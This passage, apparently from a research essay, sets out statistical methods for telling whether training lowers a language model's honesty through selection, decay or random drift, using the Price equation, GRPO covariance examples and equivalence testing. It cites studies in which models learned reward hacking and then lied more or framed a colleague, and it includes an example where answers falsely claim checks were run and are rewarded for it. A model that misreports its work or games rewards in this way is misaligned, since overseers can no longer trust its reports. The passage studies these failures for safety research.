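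Part of the answer is to repeat only the last stage. If a team wants to know how reinforcement learning affects honesty, it can train one parent model and start many short runs from that checkpoint. Baines and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning on Gemma 3 12B. Branching like this leaves the parent's own chance variation unmeasured, as in *Shallow Beliefs*. Suppose that training a parent costs ten times as much as the last stage and that each stage adds a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05:

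| Design | Cost, in last-stage runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 parent, 42 branches | 52 | 0.051 |
| 4 parents, 1 branch each | 44 | 0.035 |
| 4 parents, 3 branches each | 52 | 0.029 |

With one parent, the standard error can't fall below 0.05 no matter how many branches the team adds. The most efficient number of branches per parent is the square root of the product of the cost ratio and the variance ratio, which here is √10, or about three.

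Branching works better for comparing two versions of the last stage. If both start from the same parent, much of the parent's chance variation cancels, but the team still needs several parents to check that the difference doesn't depend on which one it used. The analysis also has to account for which parent each run came from. For example, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* estimates relearning costs from 312 runs that came from 27 source runs, and gives each source its own baseline.

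Using smaller models is another way to make replication practical, and the same study offers some support for it. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for particular skills during pretraining and measured how long this delayed each skill. Results from models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays for six skills in 7-billion-parameter models fairly closely. Small models therefore predicted the average effect, but two 7-billion-parameter runs with different seeds still differed by 0.31 logits, or about 8 percentage points for a score near 50%.

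Results from small models can also fail to carry over to larger ones. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, charter documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B in any amount, but they did affect the 12B and 27B versions. Running twenty seeds of the 4B model would have given a precise but wrong answer about the larger ones. The variance may not carry over either, since Jordan found it a hundred times larger in one size of BERT than in another. A reasonable compromise is to run many seeds at two or more small sizes, then check that a few large runs match the predictions from the small ones.

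The cheapest option is to make a narrower claim. Salas limits his main result to one set of 24 training solutions, one model and one recipe, and eight seeds support that limited result. A developer that can afford only one full-scale run can also narrow the claims in its system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. One run can support a claim that the released model is more honest than its predecessor. To credit a new training method with the improvement, the developer can repeat the training with and without that method on smaller models, as long as it discloses in the system card that it used smaller models.

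## Telling selection, decay and random drift apart

Repeated runs can show that a training method lowers honesty on average, but not why. The cause may be selection, in which the reward favours dishonest answers, or decay, in which learning something else reduces honesty. A developer can counter selection by changing the reward, but decay will continue under any reward that ignores honesty, so the developer has to train for honesty alongside the main task. If a drop in honesty is due to random drift, neither remedy is needed, and the developer can test several runs and release one that stayed honest.

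### What repeated runs can show

Suppose a model scores 90 for honesty before training, and a team trains it five times with the same method:

| What happened | Final scores of the five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | 84, 95, 88, 93, 90 | 90 |
| Selection or decay | 84, 86, 82, 85, 83 | 84 |

A team that trained only once could have got a score of 84 in either case. Random drift spreads the runs out around an unchanged average. If the random changes at different steps are independent, their variances add, so training for four times as many steps doubles the standard deviation between runs. Selection and decay both move the average, and either could have produced the scores in the lower row.

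The spread between runs also has to be larger than the test alone would produce. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had learned the advice better than another run and still behaved better. The largest such advantage in harmlessness was 18.8 points out of 100 on 24 general questions, but 4.1 on 200 questions. They sampled 50 answers to every question, so most of the larger gap probably came from how particular runs handled particular questions rather than from random variation between answers.

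Random drift can also lower the average when the score is close to its ceiling. A model that is honest 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.2, the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. If training moves the log-odds up or down by 1 at random, the model ends at either 96.1% or 76.8%. Those average 86.4%, which is 3.6 points below the starting score, even though the shifts in log-odds cancel. A team can check for this by averaging the runs' log-odds as well as their percentages.

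Selection can also look like random drift. Suppose two runs in ten happen to find a trick that involves lying to the user, and the reward then reinforces it. Which runs find the trick is a matter of chance, but selection then makes the lying more common in those runs. The final scores would spread apart and the average would fall a little. To recognise this, the team has to check which answers received higher reward within each run.

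### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists separate similar causes with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait between one generation and the next into two terms:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is an individual's trait and w is its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average. Δz is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's, and E is the average over the population. Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring.

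The covariance can change a trait that nobody selected for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the example of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who bred silver foxes from 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. If tame foxes are more likely to have floppy ears, breeding from the tame ones makes floppy ears more common.

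The other term covers transmission. If tall plants produce the most seeds but their seedlings grow shorter than their parents, the covariance raises average height while transmission lowers it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes how the two can balance, leaving the average unchanged. Honesty could likewise stay at 90% because a reward that mildly favours honest answers offsets a steady loss from other learning.

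Sampling error is the counterpart of random drift, in which luck affects which individuals breed in a small population. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) adds a separate noise term with an average of zero. Frank stresses that the resulting equation is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Its terms have to be measured before it can show which process is at work.

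Applied to honesty, the analogy gives:

change in one run = selection + decay + random drift

Selection is the part of the change in honesty that follows from the covariance between reward and honesty. Decay is a loss of honesty that recurs in every run and that this covariance doesn't explain. Random drift is the part of the change that averages out over runs.

The analogy with evolution is loosest for decay. Soubki and colleagues apply the exact Price equation to language models by treating each pair of a prompt and an answer as an individual. Its fitness is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. An answer is equally honest whichever checkpoint writes it, so Δz, the change in an individual's honesty, is zero and the transmission term vanishes. The covariance term then contains the whole change in honesty, whether selection, decay or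 drift caused it. To isolate selection, researchers have to replace the probability ratio with the reward.

The term "hitchhiking" has the same problem. Soubki and colleagues use it for any change in an unrewarded trait that comes from this covariance, so by their definition a trait that drifted at random in one run has also hitchhiked.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a programming problem during GRPO. Four pass the tests and four fail. All four failures are honest, because they admit that the program doesn't work. Two of the successes are also honest, but the other two falsely claim that the model ran checks.

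| | Honest | Dishonest | Share honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Failed answers | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| All answers | 6 | 2 | 75% |

If answers bred like foxes and only the successes had offspring, each success would have a fitness of 2 and each failure a fitness of 0. With honesty counted as 1 or 0, the covariance is the average of fitness times honesty, minus the product of the two averages:

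Cov = (2 × 2)/8 − 1 × 0.75 = −0.25

Honesty would fall from 75% to 50% in one generation. GRPO makes much smaller changes. The normalized rewards are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If the update makes each success 1% more likely and each failure 1% less likely, the two honest successes and four honest failures give a new honest share of (2 × 1.01 + 4 × 0.99)/8, or 74.75%. That is a drop of only a quarter of a point, but it would add up over thousands of groups with the same pattern. The reward doesn't measure honesty, and it lowers honesty only because both lies are among the successes.

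Now suppose three of the four successes and three of the four failures are honest. Honesty is still 75% overall, and it is also 75% among the rewarded answers. The covariance is (3 × 2)/8 − 0.75 = 0, so the reward doesn't push honesty either way. If honesty fell in run after run with groups like this one, selection on these answers couldn't be the reason.

The lopsided group could also have arisen by chance. If honesty had nothing to do with success, two dishonest answers placed at random among the eight would both land among the four successes 6 times in 28, or 21% of the time. They would both land among the failures just as often, which would push honesty up. These effects average zero over many groups, but they don't cancel exactly in any one run, and the remainder is random drift.

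### Measuring the covariance in training

A team can measure the covariance from answers that training already produces. It needs to save a sample of them with their rewards, have a judge label each answer for honesty without seeing the reward, and compute the covariance within each group. Averaging over all the groups in a run gives one number for that run.

The covariance between success and honesty needs to be computed within each prompt's group of answers, because GRPO compares an answer only with others to the same prompt. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in all eight attempts but lies in four of them, then fails a hard problem in all eight attempts and admits it every time. If success and honesty are each scored 0 or 1, their covariance across all 16 answers is −0.125. But neither group changes the weights, because every answer within a group earned the same reward.

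Each run needs to count as one observation here too, because all its groups come from one model as it changes. If a run happens to pick up a habit of lying in successful answers, thousands of its groups will show it. With half the answers successful and 75% honest, 1,600 groups of eight would give one run's covariance a standard error of about 0.002. Suppose five runs have covariances of −0.03, −0.01, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.04. Each is at least about five standard errors from zero. But their average is −0.018, with a 95% interval across the five runs of −0.042 to +0.006, so the team hasn't shown that the method selects against honesty.

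Soubki and colleagues found some evidence that such correlations predict the effects of training. They tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters through 20 GRPO updates on school mathematics problems. Before training, five features were positively correlated with correct answers, five negatively and five hardly at all. Over three runs, the positively correlated features generally rose, the negatively correlated ones generally fell, and the rest stayed close to where they started. The changes levelled off after three to five updates even though the model kept getting better at mathematics, so a correlation measured at the start may not hold for long.

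In their other experiment, Soubki and colleagues varied the correlation directly. They trained a smaller Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four options, included a user's suggestion in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and trained three times at each setting on the same underlying questions. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the models had almost no tendency to follow them. This makes sense because a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among four options. Changing how often a behavior is rewarded while holding everything else fixed is a stronger test of selection than measuring a covariance, because some other property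 of the answers could produce the covariance.

The covariance also misses any behaviour that doesn't appear in the training answers, and honesty tests often use situations that never come up in training. A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks never frames a colleague during those tasks, so the covariance between its reward and framing is zero. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, some models that had learned to hack later framed a colleague. A covariance of zero therefore doesn't rule out that training selected for a related habit that spreads to other situations.

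### Evidence for decay

Decay is hard to establish because selection and drift must be ruled out first. One reason to expect it is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. Zhang and colleagues note that later training can overwrite safety behaviour and sometimes bring back patterns from pretraining. One test for decay is therefore whether the model's answers to individual questions move back towards those of its pretrained version.

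On 1,414 general questions, the harmlessness scores of models misaligned by training on narrow harmful or risky data had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the pretrained models. This weak correlation may exist only because some questions tend to draw harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest also comparing against a pretrained model from another family, which would help to settle this.

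Decay should also appear under different rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that one model lied more on MASK, a test of lying, after reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking, and also after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable. The rise may therefore have little to do with rewarding hacks. It could be decay, or bug-fixing could also select for lying, if models learn to claim that a fix works. Measuring the covariance in the bug-fixing runs would help distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether decay or selection explains why the Olmo 7B control moved slightly towards misalignment without any hacking.

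A random reward is an imperfect control. On average it favours no kind of answer, but some models still get better at a task when trained with one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that misplaced rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already correct. A random-reward run can therefore involve real learning. If honesty fell in every such run, that would point to decay, but the decay under the real reward might be larger or smaller.

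### An error that more seeds cannot remove

Repeating a run with different seeds averages out the differences between seeds, but it doesn't correct a flaw that every run shares. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in their own experiment on whether a misaligned model can recover.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B by supervised fine-tuning, first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the misaligned answers. The risky advice made the model misaligned, as expected. Five training steps on safe advice, a total of 40 examples, nearly reversed this, and the model stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed. A small amount of safe data seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent it from returning.

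But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rebuilt the safe data so that each answer was about as long as its risky counterpart, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. They don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so each safe example may have changed the weights more.

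Rao and colleagues report no repeated training seeds, but even a hundred wouldn't have exposed their mistake. The dataset had a real average effect, which they wrongly credited to the safety of its advice. Every run would have trained on the same long answers and recovered, so the interval over runs would have been narrow. They found the mistake only by changing the data.

Answer length can also distort the covariance between reward and honesty scores in reinforcement learning. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores to long answers, the reward will seem to select for honesty. Comparing answers of similar length within each group is a useful check, but it can hide a real effect if honest answers are longer because they include important warnings.

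### Showing that honesty did not change

Developers often want to claim that training left a trait unchanged. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) make such a claim about the positions models take on contested subjects. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models by SFT, then continued with one of three methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers: DPO, its variant SimPO, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. GPT-4o rated how far each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral.

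SFT changed the models' positions quickly. One Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the later stage caused "minimal to no" drift. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preferences, the largest shift in any of the three positions was:

| Subject | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
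| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Whether these shifts are minimal depends on how large a change matters. All nine are within a limit of 0.30, and seven exceed 0.10. Most look modest compared with the effects of SFT, but a shift of 0.27 in how often a model supports one side on climate change would concern many people.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a lack of covariance between an answer's position and whether it was preferred. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets differ mostly in style and hardly at all in position, so training has little to select on. They tested this by generating a supporting and an opposing answer for each of 9,453 prompts, marking the supporting answers as preferred, and then reversing the labels. On immigration, DPO strongly increased Llama 3 3B's support when support was preferred,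 but moved it only part of the way towards opposition when the labels were reversed. PPO barely moved it either way, with changes in support of 0.00 and −0.02. They attribute this to PPO's penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. A finding of no change may therefore not hold under other settings. The study measured political positions, and honesty may behave differently.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, after only SFT, had safety scores "remarkably similar" to those of the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The error bars cover only uncertainty from the tests, and the team set no limit on how large a difference would count as similar. The result is useful for deciding where to intervene in Gemini's training, but the team warns against applying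 it to other model families.

Researchers often support such claims by reporting that the difference wasn't statistically significant. As with Schreiber and Goldstein's safe checkpoints, that may only mean that the test was noisy or there were too few runs.

Equivalence testing requires the team to show that any change is small, rather than assume so because no change was detected. Before training, the team chooses a margin, the largest change it would ignore. After training, it computes a 90% interval for the average change over runs and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. If only a loss matters, the team can check only the lower end of the interval.

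For example, suppose the margin is 3 points and five runs change by −1, +2, −4, +1 and −3 points from a precisely measured starting score. The average change is −1.0, with a standard deviation of 2.55. The table shows what the team could conclude if more runs gave the same average and standard deviation:

| Runs | 90% interval for the average change | Significantly different from zero at 5%? | Shown to be within 3 points? |
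|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3.4 to +1.4 | No | No |
| 10 | −2.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| 40 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |

With five runs, the team can't claim a loss or rule one out, but with forty it can show that honesty fell and that the fall is too small to matter by its own standard. Ruling out a change takes about as many runs as detecting one of the same size. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 5 points and the true change is zero, the team needs about 24 runs for an 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than 3 points.

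The team has to fix the margin before it sees the scores, because afterwards it could pick one just wide enough to pass. It also has to calculate the interval from the variation between runs, because one calculated from individual test answers would be too narrow, as Nadaf's was when he counted rows instead of prompts.

A single run's score can fall even when the average across runs doesn't change. The five drifting runs at the start of this section average 90, yet one of them lost 6 points. A developer who promises that a method preserves honesty needs to show how often a single run's score falls by more than the margin, as well as the average change.

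### What each claim requires

A claim of random drift requires showing that the average change is near zero, and a claim of decay requires showing that the covariance is near zero. Both therefore need a margin that defines "near zero", just as a claim of preservation does.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Random drift | Runs that differ by more than testing noise, and an average change shown to lie within a margin fixed in advance |
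| Systematic change | An average change whose interval, calculated over runs, excludes zero, and that survives matching for surface features such as answer length |
| Selection | A systematic change, a reward–honesty covariance of the same sign whose interval over runs excludes zero, and a different result when only the reward changes |
| Decay | A systematic loss, a reward–honesty covariance shown to be close to zero, and a similar loss under other rewards that ignore honesty |
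| Preservation | An average change shown to lie within a margin fixed in advance, and enough runs to show that large losses in single runs are rare |
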